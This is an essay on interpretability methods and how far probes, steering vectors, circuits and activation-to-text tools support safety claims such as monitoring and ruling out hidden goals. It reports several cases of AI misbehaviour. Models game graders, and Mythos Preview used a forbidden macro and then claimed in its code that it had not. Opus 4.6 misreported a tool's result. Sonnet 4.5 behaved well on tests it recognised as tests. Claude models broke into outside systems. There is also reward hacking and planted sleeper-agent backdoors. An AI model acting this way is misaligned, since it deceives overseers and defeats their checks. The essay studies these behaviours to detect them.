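Probes worked on BERT by 2019, several years before researchers described the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small in late 2022. The smaller BERT has 110 million parameters and GPT-2 small has 117 million. Because the models are roughly the same size, this lead doesn't show that probes reached larger models first.

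I wouldn't put much weight on a three-month reversal, because each size has only one or two studies and the dates partly reflect who had access to which model. Chinchilla belonged to the company that studied it, whereas outside researchers could hardly have published on Llama 2 before Meta released it in July 2023.

This way of counting also gives circuits too much credit, because a partial account of how Chinchilla picks a letter counts the same as a full account of how it answers the question.

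### Holding the claim fixed

Consider first the claim that a stated change to activations changes the output. A probe can't support this claim at any size unless someone also intervenes along its direction. *The Geometry of Truth* did this in Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers derived directions from one kind of statement and tested them on another, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. Adding a direction at the end of a false statement should make the model treat it as true. The score for this is

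$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}},$$

where $D$ is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real true ones. The score for making true statements look false is analogous.

| Source of the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
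|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, statements about cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic-regression probe, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first two rows show a causal effect at 70 billion parameters, but only on one kind of statement in one prompt format, so they do not establish that the model always uses a single truth direction. The direction in the last row comes from text that isn't factual, and probes trained on that text did worse than chance at recognising truth on some datasets. That direction still had a considerable effect here, perhaps because true statements in this test set were also much more probable than false ones ($r = 0.95$).

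The Chinchilla study had already shown a causal effect at the same size by copying the activations of 45 parts of the model. So steering and circuit analysis both reached models of about 70 billion parameters for this claim, roughly within a year of each other.

No method has given a complete account of a behaviour in a large language model, and probes and steering vectors aren't meant to. The account of the small network that adds numbers modulo 113 is much closer to complete, though it still fails the strictest standards.

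Truth directions show how much the two claims can differ for one property. By 2024, researchers could read and change these directions in a 70-billion-parameter model, but it was still unclear why they form. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives an end-to-end account of one way they can form, in a one-layer toy transformer. In the training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones, so a network that represents whether the text so far is true can better predict the next statement. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a direction.

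Ravfogel and colleagues found supporting evidence in pretrained language models, so the account may well apply beyond the toy model. But for now the decoding claim holds at 70 billion parameters, while the full explanation covers only one layer. People who say that circuits are behind are often comparing a finished claim about decoding with a mechanistic explanation that is still being worked out.

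### What gets more expensive as models grow

The third comparison is of how much each method can achieve with the same effort as the model grows. Chinchilla has about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but the quantities that matter to each method grow at very different rates.

| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in an activation, and weights in a linear probe's direction | 768 | 8,192 | 11 times |
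| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 156 | 5,200 | 33 times |
| Pairs in which one part can feed another | About 11,000 | About 13 million | About 1,200 times |

A probe depends on the first row. The same labelled reviews work for a small model or a large one, and the researcher's work hardly changes. A larger model needs more computation per example, but each example still takes only one run, and the classifier fitted afterwards is tiny by comparison. Zou and colleagues report that 5 to 128 examples are typically enough to find a direction, often without labels.

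Larger models can make probing easier. In *The Geometry of Truth*, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 grouped statements about numbers by surface features such as the word "eighty". The 13-billion model separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The 70-billion model separated them along a common direction for both kinds of statement. In the two larger models, probes trained on these number comparisons were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations.

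With so few examples, the examples sometimes share a superficial feature, and Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs do much worse for this reason. Checking for shortcuts and testing on other kinds of text takes extra work, but the amount depends mainly on how broad a claim the researcher wants to make, and much less on the size of the model.

Once a steering vector exists, adding it also takes almost no computing. Finding a good layer and strength takes more runs, and a person or a program has to judge the outputs.

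Computing power is mostly not the obstacle to finding circuits in large models, though the table might suggest it is. Lieberum and colleagues got the direct contributions of all 5,200 parts from one run per prompt, and they say existing techniques for locating parts scale naturally to Chinchilla. Gradient methods can estimate the importance of every connection in a few passes.

Figuring out what the parts do takes the most work. With a probe, the researcher supplies both the question and the right answers, so a computer can do the rest. For an attention head, nobody has the right answers in advance, so the researcher has to guess what it responds to, write prompts on which the guess could fail, and revise the guess when it does. The researcher has to repeat this for each new group of parts. Lieberum and colleagues call the work "very labor intensive" and say that the field has been much quicker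 to find where information flows than what the information is.

A probe may also ignore everything in the model that doesn't help to predict its label, but an explanation becomes incomplete if it ignores a part that matters. With roughly constant effort, then, the share of a behaviour that researchers can explain will probably shrink as models grow. The two circuit studies fit this pattern. In GPT-2 small, the indirect-object circuit follows the names from the input to the output, while the Chinchilla study mostly covers the last stage of answering. (The teams may not have spent similar amounts of time, so this is only an illustration.)

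Automation lowers the cost but doesn't remove it, since people still group and interpret the features in attribution graphs by hand.

Zou and colleagues make the stronger claim that circuits probably can't fully explain neural networks, even in principle. They point out that some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. This doesn't seem to follow, because a circuit can include redundant parts, as the indirect-object circuit does with its backup heads. But redundancy does make explanations longer and harder to test, which supports the more modest point about how much work circuit analysis takes.

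### The case for the ordinary comparison

The simple history is useful because it shows when people could do something with each method. By October 2023, anyone with the weights of a 13-billion-parameter chat model could extract a direction and use it to change the model's behavior. Zou and colleagues did this with the open model Vicuna-13B to defend it against nonsensical suffixes that make models comply with harmful requests. Strengthening a direction for harmfulness raised the model's refusal rate for such requests from 16% to 83%, but lowered the share of harmless requests it followed from 98% to 92%.

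On TruthfulQA, steering raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model's accuracy from 35.9% to as much as 54.0%, whereas asking for truthful answers in the prompt did not help. The Chinchilla study offered no comparable way to improve Chinchilla. Probes have since become practical enough for production monitoring, which Kramár and colleagues studied in a 2026 paper cited by Joshi and colleagues. A developer choosing a tool in 2023 would have been right to consider probes and steering far more practical than circuits.

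Even so, "could use" refers to quite different tools. The 54.0% came from recomputing the steering vector for every input, which took more than three times as much computing. A fixed vector reached 42.4%.

The comparison also leaves out what users learned about the model. In the Vicuna experiment, a probe still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones more than 90% of the time when the suffix was present. Zou and colleagues concluded that the model still recognised the requests as harmful and that something else made it comply. If so, neither the probe nor the vector identified that other cause, even though the vector largely fixed the problem on the prompts they tested. A circuit for compliance might have identified it, but nobody had found such a circuit.

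### When the wording is ahead of the evidence

This timeline also depends on how papers describe their own results. Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They counted "is decodable from" as a claim of association, "mediates" as a claim about intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims.

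| Wording compared with the method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level stronger | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels stronger | 23 | 12.4% |

One claim had no valid score. The 95% confidence interval for the share with stronger wording is about 44% to 63%. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the stronger wording, because the rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%). The average rate per paper was highest in the 16 papers on circuit discovery, at 64%, and lowest in the seven on applied or production work, at 35%.

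When seven language models classified the claims from a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5, which had done the original scoring, had a rate of 42% this time. People wrote the definitions and reviewed the worked examples, but the fact-check against the original papers covered only 43 claims. The papers were not a random sample, and the scoring ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

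Joshi and colleagues used one paper as a worked example because it describes an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which they consider a stronger claim than the paper's methods support. Several groups have nevertheless replicated the paper's findings.

The one-level gaps are also debatable. Most of them come from patching experiments that are described in mechanistic language but that the audit treats as counterfactual evidence. Intervention evidence can support a mechanistic claim, so some of these 76 claims may be justified, depending on what else each paper tested.

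The 23 two-level gaps are harder to defend. They are typically probe results reported with the verb "encodes", which makes a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model sound like an explanation of part of the model and makes circuits look further behind than they are.

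## What each kind of claim justifies about safety

How strong a claim needs to be depends on how it will be used. A decoding claim may be enough for a developer that wants to flag suspicious conversations for review. The developer would need far stronger evidence than any of the three methods has yet produced to promise that its model has no hidden goals.

### Monitoring when bad cases are rare

A monitor uses a probe to check a model's activations while the model works, and flags some cases for review. The decoding claim has to hold on the inputs the model meets in deployment, where bad cases are usually much rarer than in a test set. For this purpose it doesn't matter whether the model uses the direction the probe reads, or whether anyone can explain why the probe works.

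Suppose a probe catches 90% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and 1 case in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million cases, the numbers are:

| | Bad | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 90 | 9,999 |

The share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%,$$

so reviewers would have to read about 112 flagged cases for every real one. AUROC hides the problem. If the probe's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for both kinds of case, its AUROC is about 0.995. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 33,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm, and test sets for probes often have only hundreds or thousands of examples.

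A second check on the flagged cases helps a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms remain, so about 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a language model that reads the text may misclassify the same conversations as the probe.

In 2026, Anthropic searched its records in two stages after Claude models broke into real outside systems during four security tests. The break-ins happened because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search. The first stage used a filter, not a probe, to scan 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the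 four known incidents again and no others as serious. Filtering first cut the number of transcripts Claude had to review by a factor of about 50, but the review could not find anything the filter had missed. Finding the four incidents again is weak evidence that the filter misses little, because the investigators already knew about them when they ran it.

Probes are well suited to the first stage because the model has already computed the activations.

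### Probes for reward hacking

The company Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks where models work as agents. Between 50% and 96% of attempts involved reward hacking. Goodfire uses the term broadly, for behavior such as reasoning about hidden tests or copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently, so the figures don't mean that most attempts involved sabotage.

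The researchers found a direction by taking a difference in means on simple synthetic code examples. To see what it responds to, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing computers that are fast only during speed tests. Another was about an image-translation network that used a faint signal to hide information it would need later. Neither resembles the code used to find the direction, which is good evidence against the kind of format confound that produced misleading results in earlier probes. The check doesn't show how often harmless text activates the direction, because it covers only the strongest activations.

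Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning. The title's claim that the model "knows" it is cheating is stronger, but a developer can pause a suspicious run without deciding whether that claim is true.

The base rate is also much higher here than for rare sabotage in ordinary use, which makes reward hacking a much easier target. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, 98.9% of the alarms from the probe in the worked example would be correct, instead of 0.9%. Developers could use even a fairly noisy probe to find broken training environments and impossible tasks by averaging its scores over many attempts at the same task.

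Rare behaviour is also difficult to study because researchers often have to plant it in a model before they can test a probe. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, from 2024, examined models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Probes built from generic pairs of contrasting texts worked across several base models, triggers and kinds of misbehaviour, including writing vulnerable code and insulting the user. The researchers left open whether deception that arises naturally would be as easy to detect. The Goodfire study partly answers this for reward hacking, which researchers had not planted in its models, but not for deception about long-term goals.

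A monitor that people can understand isn't necessarily more accurate. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual MLP neurons in open models with classifiers trained on labelled examples. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap could choose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than the classifiers. Neurons might still be useful for detecting a threat that nobody has examples of yet.

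Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports a similarly disappointing result. The team had predicted that probes built on a few interpretable sparse-autoencoder features would generalize better to new kinds of data, but the prediction was mostly false.

Optimising a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the same concern about tools that translate activations into text.

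### Steering a model that recognises a test

When a model recognises a safety test as a test, monitoring is not enough to interpret the result. Researchers have to change the model's representation of "this is a test" to find out whether that representation affects its behaviour.

Anthropic ran into this problem before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them.

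The result supports the claim that subtracting this vector makes misaligned behaviour more common on these tests. This was useful to learn before release because it showed that the 0% rate depended on an internal state that might be absent in real use.

But the vector may have changed something besides test awareness, because the two prompts may also have differed in tone, apparent risk or how fictional they sounded. If the vector also made the model less cautious, some of the 8% would be due to that. Google DeepMind's team calls this a core difficulty of such experiments. A comparison with random vectors of the same length can rule out that any change of that size would have the same effect, but it can't rule out a loss of caution specific to this vector. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic is also a useful check, because it should lower test awareness without directly editing the activations.

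The 8% comes from tests that put Sonnet 4.5 in situations chosen to provoke misbehaviour, which most users never create, so it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use either. The steering only partly removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, so the rate on the same tests might have been higher without that suspicion.

A year later, models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published report on the model's capabilities and safety. For each audit transcript, an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states, and a judge scored test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice.

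| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The scale's definition, that the model "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice", is worded as an intervention claim, but the score is a judge's interpretation of readouts and a transcript. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

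The missing estimate could matter a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts and recognises the test in 43% of them. If awareness has no effect, the 1% needs no correction. If awareness suppresses all misbehaviour, the model misbehaves in about 1.75% of the transcripts where it doesn't recognise the test. The correction could be much larger if the model mostly recognises the most tempting scenarios. Comparing transcripts where the model recognises the test with those where it doesn't can't separate these possibilities, because the scenarios differ. Researchers can separate them by steering the model on the same scenarios, as long as they also measure side effects.

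### Explaining what a model did

Explaining an incident requires at least part of a mechanism, because we need to know what information the model used and how that led to the action. In the security tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. No study of activations would have revealed the misconfiguration, but a probe could test whether Claude's activations contained evidence that the systems were real, and an intervention could test whether that evidence influenced its actions.

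Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used to investigate such questions before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study:

1. The first model turns an activation $h$ into a text description $z$.
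2. The second turns $z$ back into an activation $\hat{h}$, without seeing the original.
3. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2$.

Training both on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 was enough to reconstruct 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 60% to 80%. The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They stay readable because of the initial training on summaries and a penalty on drifting too far from that starting point.

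A description from such a tool is therefore a hypothesis. One investigation in the audit shows how the researchers turned a hypothesis into an explanation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. The word "vodka" in the prompt was probably not the cause, because references to Russian appeared before it and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne". In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

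This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. They searched the data and found such examples. The match is persuasive because the hypothesis predicted a specific flaw outside the model, in its training data. Retraining without those examples would have tested more directly whether they caused the switching.

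In a second investigation, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus misreported the tool's result as 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

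They checked the explanation with an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. When the model produced its answer, it attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's output. The graph supports the part of the explanation about where 491 came from, but provides much less evidence about intent. The graph is also only a hypothesis, so it is weaker evidence than the discovery of the faulty training data.

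Some of the most interesting descriptions are the hardest to check. In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a variable to its code stating that it had not used one. The descriptions contained reasoning about misleading a grader that appeared nowhere in the model's written output.

In a small experiment, the researchers tested whether Opus 4.6 acts on unspoken thoughts about grading. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took a description of the activation at the token ending the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector at that token alone made odd answers more common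 than adding a random vector did, and the model still always gave a number.

The edited text didn't mention which number to choose, so the vector probably acted on something that came before the choice. This is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward affects its answer in this experiment. It doesn't confirm the account of Mythos Preview, which is a different model in a different situation. The researchers also say Opus's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

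The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text on Korean historical records, one description cited a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more often right than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Such errors make sense given the training objective, because a description that names the wrong chronicle may still help the second model reconstruct an activation about Korean history.

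Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model is thinking that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether their measure of test awareness changed when it should. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the description of any of 50 random tokens referred to an evaluation. The measure was higher on tests than in real use, and it changed as expected when they steered the model or made the tests more realistic, even where the model said almost nothing about being tested. In one test, Opus declined to blackmail an engineer without voicing any suspicion, while a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

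The measure wrongly flagged only two of 50 real coding transcripts. That is a low rate for a method that checks 50 tokens, since an error rate of 0.1% per token would flag about 5% of transcripts if the errors were independent. But both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests that the measure can detect a representation of evaluations as a topic even when the model doesn't believe it is being evaluated.

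*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that these tools fail as explanations, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and as monitors, because they can describe thoughts the model didn't have. Both objections seem right about a description taken by itself. They apply much less to an audit that uses descriptions to decide what to investigate next, as in the language-switching case. Automated auditors with access to the tool also found the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour more often than auditors without it, and could do so without seeing the data that had caused the behaviour.

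### Ruling out a hidden goal

One good example is enough to show that a model is misaligned, but ruling misalignment out requires accounting for everything else the model might do. Neel Nanda, who heads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

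How little depends on how good the search was. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden goal before the search and $s$ the probability that the search would find one if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing

$$P(\text{hidden goal}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 10\%$, the results are:

| Chance that the search finds a hidden goal | Probability of a hidden goal after finding nothing |
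|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

So a good search can be reassuring without a complete account of the model, if we know $s$. Researchers can estimate $s$ for goals they planted. Nobody knows $s$ for a goal that arose during ordinary training, and it could be much lower if the model had learned to conceal the goal.

A model that fails questions on a subject may still have the knowledge needed to answer them. Developers usually rely on such questions to check "unlearning", which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had supposedly forgotten dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods that generalised best seemed to work much like a backdoor.

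Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find planted behaviours. The comparison makes the search easier because the auditor only has to look for changes, but it can't reveal a problem that the original model already had.

To conclude from a failed search that there is nothing to find, researchers would need a nearly complete account of the model, covering rare inputs as well as typical ones. No such account exists for any deployed model. Google DeepMind's team writes that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, and gives several reasons. Sparse autoencoders leave a large error that shows no sign of going away. Models compensate when researchers remove parts, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Models that call tools and act over many steps perform far more complicated computations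 than a single prediction requires. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he doesn't see a realistic world in which people understand enough to give the robust guarantees that some want. He has worked toward complete explanations himself, and led the study that came close to one for modular addition.

### Two laboratories change direction

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had moved from full reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts each project with a safety problem that matters for future models, and measures progress on a "proxy task" that it can test on today's models. If the problem is that models act differently when they are being tested, the proxy task is to suppress a current model's awareness of being tested. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting,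 probes and steering, and developing new ones only when those fail.

The argument draws on the team's experience of spending much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by reducing reconstruction error for a given number of active features. Looking back, the researchers couldn't say what a lower but non-zero error meant, or what error would be good enough. They learned more from practical tasks, where sparse autoencoders were good at revealing unexpected things inside a model but worked less well than a purpose-built dataset when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

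A proxy task can still be about understanding, for example when it tests whether an explanation predicts what a change to the prompt will do. The team acknowledges the main danger, that a method can succeed at the task without serving its purpose. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing the networks into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and basic research that describes how models think at other levels of abstraction.

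Lindsey's reasons concern the models more than the methods. Reading a model's written reasoning may soon catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. There are also more real incidents to investigate. These reasons imply that other work has become more urgent, not that full understanding is impossible.

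### Does success on a task carry over?

Joshi and colleagues accept that the pragmatic approach has produced useful results, but argue that success on a proxy task doesn't show when the method will work elsewhere. To show that, researchers have to say what quantity they are estimating, which changes to the model they tested, and which other explanations fit the same results.

A steering vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests in every test may still fail against new attacks. The vector might help the model recognise harm, or it might make the model refuse any request that looks unusual. If all the harmful test prompts look unusual, both explanations fit the results, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them. Only a vector that helps the model recognise harm would still work against an attack that puts a harmful request in ordinary language. Joshi and colleagues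 compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

The objection is sound, but the pragmatic approach can accommodate much of it. Google DeepMind's team also tells researchers to test on different distributions and to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from what they care about. Joshi and colleagues add a way to choose the next test, which is to find one where the remaining explanations predict different results.

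Joshi and colleagues also argue that causal theory can provide guarantees. Under suitable assumptions, a method provably recovers certain concepts whatever the model's size. The guarantees depend heavily on those assumptions, and Joshi and colleagues say the practical question is whether they hold in deployment. The pragmatic researchers face a similar question. Joshi and colleagues' position doesn't require a complete account of a model. A researcher can know why one vector works, and roughly where it will stop working, while most of the model remains unexplained.

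### The case for continuing to seek complete accounts

The most direct argument for complete accounts is that some safety questions seem to require them. If a hidden goal affects a model's behaviour on only one input in a billion, a proxy task or a sample of ordinary conversations probably won't reveal it.

Some researchers also think the prospects are better than the two laboratories suggest. Much of the pessimism comes from superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting unrelated concepts share neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy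 to interpret. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single main function. In tests against random text, short descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. Using the descriptions to simulate strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

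Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote a Gospel. The neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs, but it adds the same name to the output both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

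These results weaken one of the main reasons for giving up on complete accounts, but they are far from ruling out a hidden goal. The 2.9% rise in average loss doesn't show whether rare behaviour was preserved, because losing a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts would hardly change the average. The 95% figure also has a base-rate problem. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and its description is wrong about 5% of the other passages, the description produces about 50 false predictions for every correct one. A dictionary of neurons also doesn't yet explain how millions of them work together.

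In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argues that demanding a practical benefit within ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that created the present risks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that competition with simpler methods selects for work that scores well, which may not be the work that produces understanding. The historical examples are weak evidence because they leave out the curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere. The point about selection seems stronger, because a young method may need years before it beats a mature one.

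Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. They write that as models grow, deceptive behaviour may go undetected, and guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail without warning. Many circuits can pass every standard test, and a developer who treats one of them as the explanation may stop looking for others. A developer may also trust a monitor too much because it has an excellent benchmark score. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures, and recommend combining them with tests of behaviour.

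### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about priorities, but several points are factual, and experiments could settle some of them.

One question is whether large models can be broken into parts that people can describe. Google DeepMind's team cites the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders as a reason for doubt, while the neuron studies suggest that the models' own parts were more readable all along. A good test would be to combine descriptions of many neurons to predict behaviour that nobody had looked at when writing the descriptions. If the predictions fail because small errors accumulate, as they did in the proofs about much smaller transformers, good descriptions of single neurons won't be enough.

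The two sides also disagree about how well a method will carry over to a new model or situation. Pragmatic researchers treat present models as the best available stand-ins for future ones. Joshi and colleagues expect methods to fail more often when their success is unexplained. Developers could test this by developing a probe or steering procedure on one model, applying it unchanged to the next, and publishing both failures and successes.

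The evidence so far is mixed on whether an explanation makes a method more robust. Google DeepMind's interpretable probes mostly generalised no better than ordinary ones. In the audit of Opus 4.6, a hypothesis about the model's internal state led to the discovery of a fault in the training data, which the developers could then correct. Explanations may help more with repairing a model than with building a detector, but a few cases aren't enough to tell.

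Finally, people disagree about how soon human-level AI will arrive. Google DeepMind's team gives substantial weight to it arriving within two to five years of the team's announcement, and therefore values work that produces useful results in that period. The team says it would want frequent feedback from practical tasks even if human-level AI were 20 years away. Someone who expects it to take decades could still reasonably support a research programme that has produced nothing practical after ten years.
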